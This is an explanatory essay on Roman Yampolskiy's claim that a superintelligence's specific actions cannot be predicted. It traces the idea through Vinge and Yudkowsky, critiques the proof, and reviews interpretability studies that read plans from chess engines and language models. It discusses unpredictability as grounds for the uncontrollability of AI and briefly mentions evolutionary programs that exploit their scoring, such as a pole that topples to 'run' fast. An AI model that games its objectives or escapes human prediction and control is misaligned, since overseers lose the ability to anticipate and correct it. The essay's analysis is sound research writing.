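# Yampolskiy's unpredictability thesis: why a smarter system's actions cannot be foreseen

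## What Yampolskiy claims and where the idea came from

According to the unpredictability thesis, nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence (an AI system smarter than any person) will take, even with full knowledge of its goals. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presented the thesis as an impossibility result for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and gave a one-paragraph proof. He has since made it part of a wider argument that people cannot control a superintelligence. The idea is older, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge encountered it in the 1960s while trying to write fiction about an amplified mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, developed it in 2008 with examples from chess.

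Chess is still the simplest example of the difficulty. A novice playing a strong engine knows the rules, sees the whole board and knows that the engine plays to win, but cannot reliably predict its next move. The novice can rule out a few absurd moves and sometimes guess correctly. To be right every time, the novice would have to play as well as the engine, because anyone who could foresee all its moves could make them. Yampolskiy's proof extends this reasoning to everything a superintelligence might do.

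### The wording of the thesis

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the "specific actions" an intelligent system will take to pursue its objectives, even if we know its terminal goals. He does not explain each qualifier individually, but his other remarks make most of their meaning clear.

"Precisely" sets a high standard for the prediction. A novice who expects some knight move, or gives one particular capture a 30% chance, has made a useful prediction about the engine but not a precise one. Yampolskiy states that statistical analysis can still do better than chance, but he claims that such analysis has a limit, which is most noticeable with superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains.

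"Consistently" means over the whole run of decisions, so a few easy correct guesses do not count against the thesis. In some chess positions there is only one legal move, and in others one recapture is so obvious that a beginner will find it. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy writes of predicting "all decisions" of a higher intelligence, and of developers who did not know what their program would do on every turn. Read this way, the claim is weaker than it first sounds. It would still hold if an observer foresaw 999 of a system's 1,000 decisions, and whether the missed one mattered would depend on which decision it was.

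"Specific actions" are the steps a system takes, as opposed to the result. Yampolskiy grants that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. He compares this to ordinary physics, where we can usually predict how a process will turn out without knowing what particular atoms do.

The last qualifier concerns terminal goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. A person who works only to pay for sailing has sailing as a terminal goal and money as an instrumental one. Yampolskiy writes "even if we know" because he argues that knowing a system's terminal goals is not enough to predict its actions. "There are infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world", he writes, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Someone who knew that a system's goal was to eliminate a disease would still not know whether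 it would develop a vaccine or quarantine a continent. He adds that in most real cases people will not even know the precise goal, since it may be as vague as making the world better.

Yampolskiy's definition applies to "an intelligent system", his abstract to a smarter-than-human one, and his proof only to superintelligence. He also says that unpredictability is already visible in IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. He writes that their developers did not know what each program would decide on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. All three were superhuman at a single kind of task but far below human level at nearly everything else, so they illustrate the definition but are not examples of the superintelligence his proof covers.

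Yampolskiy also mentions two results from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some processes do is to run them. Yampolskiy calls such results strongly related to his subject, but they apply even to programs with no intelligence, while his own thesis depends on the predictor being less intelligent than the system it is trying to predict.

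He does not treat unpredictability as all or nothing, and suggests measuring its amount with Bayesian surprise, a quantity from research on attention. It compares what an observer believes before and after seeing something:

surprise = Σ P(h | D) × log₂ [ P(h | D) / P(h) ]

Here h stands for each hypothesis the observer is considering, P(h) is the probability the observer gave it before seeing the data D, and P(h | D) is its probability afterward. Say a novice watches the engine give up its queen and puts an 80% chance on a blunder and 20% on a winning plan. After a few more moves, the novice revises these to 5% and 95%. The surprise in those moves is about 1.9 bits. Yampolskiy proposes, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted, but he does not derive this.

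Bayesian surprise is an awkward measure for the thesis because it tracks how much an event changes an observer's beliefs, while the thesis is about failed predictions. For example, no event with two outcomes is harder to predict than the toss of a fair coin. But if the observer already knows the coin is fair, a toss doesn't change their beliefs about the coin, so the Bayesian surprise about it is zero.

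Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but that people can still strive for safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design. He is therefore not claiming that a superintelligence would be random, that nothing about it can be known, or that safety research is pointless.

### Vinge's unwritable story

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", a line Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph. Wiener's remark is partly about speed, while Vinge approached the problem as a fiction writer and focused on intelligence itself.

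In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he planned a story about the first man whose mind was directly linked to a computer. The plot began with experiments on chimpanzees, and his younger sister found everything except the chimpanzee dull. So Vinge wrote that part as "Bookworm, Run!", in which a chimpanzee with a vast store of secret government information in its memory escapes from an underground base. The editor John W. Campbell bought it for the magazine *Analog*. Vinge meant to go on to "the important story, the one with a human hero". When he later tried to write something like it, Campbell rejected it and told him that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

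An author can write about a chimpanzee made roughly as clever as a human, because the author can do the chimpanzee's thinking. But a plot consists largely of what its characters decide to do, and the author cannot come up with the plans that a human hero made far cleverer than the author would need.

Vinge turned this writing problem into a forecast. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first published piece on the singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones. His best-known statement of the idea came ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effect. Those who tried to extrapolate carefully from technology "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed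 the unknowable a million years ahead, and now found it a few decades away.

The essay also distinguishes two ways of being smarter than a person. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which Vinge illustrates by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. The distinction affects how broadly the unpredictability thesis applies, because a person with enough time might retrace every step of a mind that is merely fast, but extra time might not help with a strongly superhuman one.

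Vinge's claim is in one respect much broader than Yampolskiy's, because it covers the whole course of events after the singularity rather than the particular decisions of one system. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called those events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Taken literally, the comparison would rule out every kind of prediction, including the statistical predictions and forecasts of overall behaviour that Yampolskiy allows.

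### Yudkowsky's posts and Vinge's Principle

Yudkowsky applied the idea to a smarter system's next move, rather than to the fate of civilisation, in three blog posts published on 24, 25 and 26 October 2008. Yampolskiy cites all three: *Expected Creative Surprises*, *Belief in Intelligence* and *Aiming at the Target*.

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines playing chess against two opponents. One is Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. The other is a computer that chooses its moves at random. For each position, Yudkowsky, a weak player, estimates how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move, and the computer draws a move with those probabilities. His forecast for any given turn is therefore the same for both opponents, yet he would beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it,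 but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed. The example distinguishes the unpredictability of intelligence from noise, which a definition based only on failed prediction does not.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is the better player if he would forecast the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. He answers that he expects Kasparov to win the game. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city cannot foresee any of the turns but is confident of the destination. *Aiming at the Target* extends this to agents in general. If Yudkowsky believes that an agent is highly intelligent and knows something about its preferences, he expects it to bring about outcomes that rank high among them. *Measuring Optimization Power*, which followed on 27 October, gives a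 way to measure such success. Yudkowsky ranks possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then asks what fraction are at least as good as the one it brought about. A fraction of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits of what he calls optimization power.

From about 2015, Yudkowsky and others wrote short reference entries on these ideas for Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. *Vinge's Principle* states that in rich domains, meaning those too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. According to the entry, programmers who want a chess program to play at a superhuman level must therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". The entry pairs the principle with Vingean uncertainty, in which the observer grows surer of the final result while growing less sure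 of the next move.

Yampolskiy restates the principle as the inability of a lower intelligence to accurately predict all decisions of a higher one. He omits the restriction to rich domains and the phrase about machine aid. Each omission makes the claim broader and easier to attack.

Arbital's contributors applied the principle to an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself or rewrites its own code. The agent must decide whether to approve the new design without knowing what the successor will perceive, what internal state it will be in or what it will do, so it has to rely on general reasoning about the design. Yampolskiy quotes this point too. Human engineers who build a system smarter than themselves face the same task.

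### Publication

Yampolskiy dated the preprint 29 May 2019. World Scientific published the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* in 2020, with an added subtitle about the impossibility of accurately predicting all of a smarter agent's actions. The two abstracts differ by only a few minor words. The new subtitle is more careful because "all actions" makes explicit what "consistently" only implies.

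Unpredictability then became the topic of the second chapter of Yampolskiy's book *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). It is the first in a series of limits the book discusses, followed by chapters on unexplainability and incomprehensibility, unverifiability, unownability and uncontrollability. Yampolskiy had first published the result on its own, but in the book it is one of several supports for a conclusion about control.

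### Unexplainable, unverifiable, uncontainable

Unexplainability concerns the reasons for a decision. Yampolskiy claims that no explanation of an advanced system's decision can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. If a neural network turns down a loan application, a complete list of its weights and calculations would be accurate, but no applicant or bank officer could understand it. The explanation "Your income is too low" is easy to understand but leaves out most of what went into the decision. A clerk who has watched the network for a year may still predict its decisions very well. People can also explain a decision they failed to predict, as when a grandmaster clearly explains, after the game, a chess engine's sacrifice that nobody at the board foresaw.

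Unverifiability is the difficulty of proving with complete certainty that a piece of software is correct, a problem Yampolskiy had written about in 2017. Engineers can run an aircraft's autopilot in a simulator to find out what it will do in a given situation, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do the right thing in every situation. If they write a second program to check the autopilot, they must either trust that program or check it with a third.

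Cognitive uncontainability is harder to separate, because Yampolskiy offers the term as another name for unpredictability. Arbital's contributors use it more broadly, to mean that a person cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, the classic cause is that the agent is smarter than we are. But a smarter agent is not always uncontainable. A perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. This is true only if the program is confined to the game. If it could get onto the internet and pay people to act for it, for example by punching its opponent, its options would include everything that money can buy.

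Uncontainability also has a strong form, in which people would fail to recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is an eleventh-century household trying to keep cool. They could understand a scheme to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. The chess novice is usually better off, since a stronger player can show why the engine's move was good.

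Arbital's contributors also say that a system less competent overall than a person can still surprise people when it searches a part of a rich domain that they handle badly. An evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps those that score best, has virtually no general intelligence. Yet if a programmer wants simulated creatures that run and scores them by how fast they move, the algorithm may settle on a tall pole that topples over. The contributors think most anecdotes about programs that do surprising things fit this pattern. Yampolskiy repeats their point and cites a survey of such cases in digital evolution. The argument from chess does not explain these cases. The programmer was more intelligent than the algorithm but had not considered that falling is a way of moving fast.

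## The proof, step by step

Yampolskiy argues by contradiction, assuming the opposite of his thesis and deriving something impossible from it. The numbered steps below set out the proof.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Anyone who can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
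4. So some person is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies a chess version of this argument to Deep Blue and concludes only that someone who could predict the engine's moves would play as well as the engine. That version is hard to fault because a chess player's strength depends only on the moves. Most of the problems with Yampolskiy's proof come from replacing "plays as well" with "is as smart" without defining "smart".

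Step 2 is nearly trivial once we read it carefully. "Making" a decision has to mean choosing what to do rather than doing it, because a person who can't place ten thousand phone calls at once might still foresee that a system will. The prediction also has to arrive in time. Someone who needs a century with pencil and paper to work out the system's next move has reproduced the decision too late to predict it.

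### Perfect and imperfect prediction

The proof rules out only perfect prediction, because the contradiction arises only if the person in step 1 matches the superintelligence on every decision. Someone who matches it on most decisions could still be much less intelligent.

An observer who cannot predict every action may still predict most of them. Suppose, for example, that an observer correctly predicts 60% of a chess engine's moves, and each success is independent of the others. If the engine makes 40 moves in a game, the observer can expect to get 24 right, but the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.6 to the power of 40, or about one in 750 million. Even an observer who was right on 98% of moves would predict the whole game perfectly less than half the time.

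In practice, successes are not independent, because misses tend to cluster in difficult positions, so the exact odds would differ. Steps further ahead may also be harder to predict than the next one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move across a grid to a goal, one step at a time. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify the model's planned steps. The model's activity before it reasoned about a move held more information about longer plans, while its activity afterward related more to the next step. An observer who read the model just before it acted would therefore learn less about the later steps than one who read it before it reasoned.

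Accuracy of 60% is excellent for someone betting on the engine's next move, but it is of little use to someone who must be sure that a system will never take one particular disastrous action.

### Smarter overall, but not on every decision

"Smarter than any person" describes a system's general ability, while steps 2 and 3 concern individual decisions. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, as Arbital acknowledges, or when a chess move is forced, a superintelligence can do no better than a person who already knows the best play. These cases do not refute the proof, because its conclusion is only that no person can predict all of the system's decisions.

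The proof also considers only one person at a time. Suppose Ann can predict all of a system's decisions except the financial ones, and Ben can predict all except the engineering ones. Neither is as smart as the system, so the system still counts as smarter than any person. But if Ann and Ben each know which decisions they can't predict, together they can predict all of them. To rule this out, Yampolskiy would have to define a superintelligence as smarter than any group of people working together, which is a much stronger condition.

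Unpredictability also does not require a difference in intelligence. Two equally strong chess players cannot foresee all of each other's moves, because many positions offer several equally good ones. A person may mispredict a superintelligence for the same reason. The mistake then doesn't matter, because the move the person expected was just as good.

### Predicting with a copy

The biggest gap is in step 3, the claim that anyone who can make the same decisions is equally smart. Suppose a person who barely knows the rules of chess has an exact copy of a chess engine that uses no randomness. The person is a terrible player but can predict every move the original will make by entering each position into the copy.

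Yampolskiy could reply that the copy made the prediction and the person merely reported it. That is a fair description, but it reduces the thesis to a claim about what people can predict unaided. Astronomers use computers to predict eclipses, and eclipses still count as predictable. Unlike Yampolskiy's thesis, Arbital's wording of Vinge's Principle allows for such aid.

A better reply is that copies are hard to use outside games. The copy must receive the same inputs as the original, many of which lie in the future, and it must make the same random choices. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues ran four reasoning models (language models that write out their reasoning before answering) ten times on each prompt. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to different behaviour in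 different runs, such as complying with a request in one and refusing it in another. In one example, the model had a 70% chance of complying when its first sentence began with "Okay" and a 40% chance when it began with "Alright". Someone with a copy of such a model can run it many times to estimate how likely each behaviour is, but cannot tell which one the original will produce.

However, trusting a copy is fairly easy because engineers can check that two programs are identical and receive identical inputs without understanding any of their decisions.

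### Reading plans inside a network

An observer may also be able to read a system's plans from its internal activity, without running it to the end. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests this on Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers removed this search and studied only the network that proposes moves. That network processes each position once and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

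*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker version of it could not. It then trained a probe to find the square where Leela's side would move on the third move of the winning line, after its own first move and the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time. Probes trained on a version of Leela with random weights were right only 15% of the time, so the first probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

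A second experiment tested whether Leela uses this information. The researchers altered a small detail of each position and recorded the network's activity. They then copied the activity on one square into the network while it processed the original position. When they copied the activity on the square of the third move, Leela became much less likely to find the right first move. The average effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, every other square had less than a third of that effect on average, measured in log odds.

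Jenner and colleagues' probe is a small formula fitted to examples, and it cannot play chess. A weak player could use it to learn of a move they would never have found, which is another reason to doubt step 3. But without its search, Leela plays only at about the level of a very strong human. The researchers also used only puzzles that Leela solves and that have one best line, so the 92% does not apply to ordinary positions. The probe also learned from puzzles with known solutions. For a superintelligence, the only known answers might be its own past actions, which may not resemble the ones people most want to predict.

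In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, a later study of Leela, Cruz (2025) looked as far as the seventh move of the line. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, and its accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than for a random network. Cruz also found that Leela considers alternative lines of play, so an observer may find several plans and have to work out which one the network will follow.

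Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that even a correct plan inside the network may not determine its move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela favours the right move at some intermediate layer but ends up choosing a wrong one. Probes could still read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. But Leela's last layers favour safe play, and in 68% of these puzzles it chose a quiet move. When they adjusted the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of them. An observer who took the winning line for Leela's plan would therefore have predicted its next move incorrectly.

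Researchers have also found signs of planning in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Kortukov and colleagues trained probes on the activity of their reasoning models after each sentence. The probes identified which of two behaviours was more likely to follow with 64% to 91% accuracy, and were most accurate at predicting refusals. These results do not yet amount to a general method. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the work on Leela, and similar work on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, as "task-specific and horizon-bound".

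Probes therefore undermine step 3, although they fall far short of perfect prediction, which is the only kind the proof rules out. A person using such a tool no longer has to be as capable as the system, but does need a reason to trust what the tool shows. An exact copy is easy to trust, while a probe needs a lot of testing first. Someone who cannot follow the system's reasoning can check how often the probe was right in the past, but has no independent way to tell whether it is right about a new kind of decision.

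### Teaching the predictor

People can also get better at predicting a system by learning from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that appear in its games but not in human ones. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and then removed those that were not new enough.

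Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
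|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample is small. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general.

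The players had to find the best move rather than guess AlphaZero's, so the study did not quite measure prediction. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that after studying, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. They might have scored higher if asked to predict AlphaZero's move.

The first round gives Yampolskiy some support, since world champions matched AlphaZero's moves only a quarter of the time, although the researchers had deliberately looked for positions where its play was hard to understand. The second round suggests that a modest amount of study can nearly double that figure. The grandmasters were still weaker than AlphaZero afterward, so people can become much better at predicting a system without becoming as strong as it is.

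### Yampolskiy's later assessment

Yampolskiy has acknowledged some of the proof's weaknesses. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed more than forty impossibility results and recorded whether each had a proof. For the unpredictability of superhuman AI, they entered "yes" but marked the proof as not rigorous and added the question "definition of superhuman?"

They explain that the proof depends on an unstated definition of "unaligned superhuman intelligence". The word "unaligned" is puzzling, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the system's goals agree with ours. But they are right that a definition is missing. In the same survey, they define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, but this does not help the proof. Someone who copies a machine's decisions has not shown that ability, so step 3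 is false on this definition.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also concede that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. They ask, "short of perfection, how much predictability is sufficient?" but do not answer. They write that impossibility results in general become much less strict once we allow for uncertainty, and that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable even though absolute ones are not.

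### A version that survives

The proof can avoid most of these objections if it compares performance instead of intelligence. Take a large set of separate decisions and a way of scoring them, such as the system's own goal. Suppose the system scores higher on average than any person or group could, even with all the tools and time available to them. Suppose also that these people could carry out any option the system might choose. If they could predict every decision in time, they could do the same thing and score as well as the system, which contradicts the first supposition. So they must fail to predict some of its decisions in time.

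The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. Let g be the average margin, in points per decision, by which the system beats the best that people can do. Let L be the most that a wrong choice can cost on any one decision, and let e be the share of decisions that people mispredict. If they copy their predictions, they lose at most e × L points per decision on average. But they must lose at least g, or they would do better than the best that people can do. Therefore:

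e ≥ g / L

If the system outscores people by an average of 2 points per decision and no mistake loses more than 20 points, people must mispredict at least 10% of its decisions. If a single mistake can lose up to 1,000 points, the minimum falls to 0.2%. A system could then be far better than people at a task even if they correctly predicted 998 of every 1,000 of its decisions.

This version needs no definition of intelligence, and it allows for copies and probes. If people could match the system's score by using a copy of it, the system would no longer outperform them and the argument would not apply. If a system outperforms people and all their tools, people will mispredict some of its decisions, including some where the mistake lowers their score.

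## Predicting the outcome without predicting the actions

Someone who mispredicts many of a system's decisions may still be able to predict their outcome. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. For example, a weak chess player facing Deep Blue can't predict its tenth move but knows that Deep Blue will win.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

To explain how an observer can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, Arbital adapts Yudkowsky's comparison of Kasparov with a randomised player. Its version compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the observer gives to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore always the same for both players.

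The forecasts may even be well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer who gives each a 5% chance is certain to be calibrated. But the RandomBlue built on that forecast picks legal moves at random, and almost anyone could beat it.

A made-up position shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the player can either make a quiet move, which the observer thinks would give a 60% chance of winning, or sacrifice the queen. The observer is 90% sure the sacrifice is a blunder, which would cut the chance of winning to 20%, but allows a 10% chance that it is brilliant and would raise the chance of winning to 95%. Deep Blue can tell which it is and will sacrifice only if the move is brilliant, so the observer sees a 10% chance that Deep Blue will sacrifice. RandomBlue therefore sacrifices 10% of the time, whether or not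 the move is good. To isolate the effect of this one move, suppose Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both cases.

| Observer's estimate | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sacrifice | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of winning, before the move | 63.5% | 56.75% |
| Chance of winning, after the quiet move | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of winning, after the sacrifice | 95% | 27.5% |

After the sacrifice, Deep Blue's opponent should expect to do worse than before, while RandomBlue's opponent should expect to do better. Before the move, Deep Blue's and RandomBlue's chances differ by only about seven percentage points, but RandomBlue gambles like this on every turn of a real game, and its losses add up.

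The same reasoning applies to most moves that surprise an observer. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so it must have rated the surprising move above the one the observer expected. The expected move may have been worse than it looked, but the surprising move also had to beat every other alternative, so it was probably much better than the observer thought.

All this depends on the observer not being able to work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules determine whether the sacrifice is brilliant. The observer's 10% reflects unfinished calculation rather than missing information. An observer who could finish the calculation would know Deep Blue's move, apart from ties between equally good ones. RandomBlue would then copy that move every time, and the two players would be equally strong. A commenter on *Expected Creative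 Surprises* made a similar point about a player that draws its moves from Kasparov's forecasts of himself. It would be very strong, and if Kasparov could solve chess, it would be as strong as he is.

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that predicting an outcome without the steps is special. One pointed out that a pinball's bounces are hard to predict, but everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another answered that the probabilities of the separate bounces are enough to work out where the ball will finish. Predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to win, because the probabilities of his separate moves would give the same result for his randomised double.

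A third reader gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. This is a closer match to Kasparov, since the thermostat also adjusts its actions to reach a target. The example suggests that goal-directed control in general makes outcomes predictable, even when the system is no smarter than the observer.

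Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the idea in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, they could predict that the chess engine Stockfish 17 would beat them, but not which moves it would make. They argue that the smarter an AI system acting in the real world is, the harder it is to predict its exact actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward.

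The chess example makes predicting the outcome look easier than it is. Everyone knows Stockfish's goal, and its human opponent is far weaker. If Stockfish plays an identical copy of itself, an observer has no reason to predict a win for either side. An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can predict only that the system will probably achieve it.

### Measuring the surprise

Bayesian surprise, the measure of changed beliefs that Yampolskiy proposes, can be applied to the same two players. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that Deep Blue is heading for a quiet endgame and gives a 10% chance to an attack on the king. After an unexpected move, the observer changes these to 20% and 80%. The surprise is:

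0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ −0.43 + 2.40 ≈ 1.97 bits

If RandomBlue made the same move, the observer would have considered it just as unlikely. But the observer knows RandomBlue has no plan, so the move changes no beliefs about a plan and the Bayesian surprise is zero. In this respect Bayesian surprise suits Vingean uncertainty well, because it distinguishes two players whose moves are equally improbable.

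The example does not support Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. The surprise can never exceed 3.32 bits, which it would reach if the observer became certain of the attack. This limit depends only on the 10% probability the observer initially gave the attack, so a cleverer opponent could not raise it, even though the gap in intelligence can grow without limit.

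### Convergent means and physical limits

Observers may also be able to predict some of the means a superintelligence will use without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. Its pipes are presumably made of hard metal so that they keep their shape, and its cables are presumably superconducting so that they carry power efficiently. Someone could recognise these as good engineering without knowing what the machine is for. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different terminal goals to seek the same means, such as energy and other resources.

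Yampolskiy accepts this and goes further. He writes that instrumental goals are universal and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. He suggests that these goals may all reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. These predictions are compatible with his unpredictability thesis, because an observer may be confident that a system will try to acquire more computing power without knowing whether it will buy, rent or steal it. "Universal" may be too strong, since an agent with a small goal that it can reach at once might gain little from extra resources.

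In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen each replied to Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable, arguing that much would remain predictable. Yampolskiy quotes both in his review of what people can predict, although they wrote 21 years before he published his proof.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested forecasting the result in more detail by listing the values that a superintelligence's creators are likely to hold and asking what the world would look like if each were fully realised. He reasoned that the creators can influence the superintelligence's values, and that it will be powerful enough to make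 the world fit them.

This is Vingean uncertainty applied to the whole future, and it depends on the creators giving the system the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that the creators might make a serious mistake, and that a forecaster who knew the dominant value might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy it.

Nielsen argued that a prediction need not be certain to be useful, and that people can start by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. One of his examples was the discovery in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists derived this from principles they had known since the 1920s. People can therefore find new limits on a superintelligence just by working out further consequences of what they already know.

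It is hard to know which limits are real. An Arbital passage that Yampolskiy quotes gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, which chemistry seems to rule out for any agent, however smart. But the passage also notes that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what the twentieth would be able to do, and asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of nature.

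A system's situation can also limit what it does. In an example from Arbital, a novice cannot imagine everything that a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice is confident of this because the program has no arms, and that confidence would not carry over to a system that can hire people to upset the board.

### Irreducible systems at a coarser scale

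Some systems are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to goals or intelligence. Nobody, however intelligent, can find out what a computationally irreducible process will do without running it.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such processes become predictable if the observer wants less detail. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change together in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is either 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and some produce patterns that look random.

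For each rule, the two physicists grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and threw away some of the information about each block. They then looked for a second rule that would correctly predict the blocks without the missing details, and found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and recorded only whether all three were 1. These groups follow rule 128, under which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1. Any solid stretch of 1s therefore shrinks steadily from its ends. An observer can easily predict this shrinking while ignoring the apparent randomness at smaller scales.

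Some of the coarser rules are as complicated as the originals, so the figure of 240 does not mean that 240 rules are predictable. No one has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the simple prediction they found for it was trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterward. An observer who knows this still knows very little about what the automaton will do.

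Yampolskiy cites this work as a practical demonstration of predictability. It shows that a system can be unpredictable in detail and predictable in outline, but for a different reason than in chess. The coarse pattern in rule 146 is predictable because the discarded details don't affect it. In chess, one pawn move can decide the game, and the result is predictable because the stronger player keeps responding to such details.

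### A known goal and unknown beliefs

An agent's actions can also be unpredictable because nobody knows what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer about an AI system's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one.

Their assumptions favour the observer. The system acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and has unlimited data on its decisions and their results. The system is also "grounded", meaning its beliefs about each decision's effects are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

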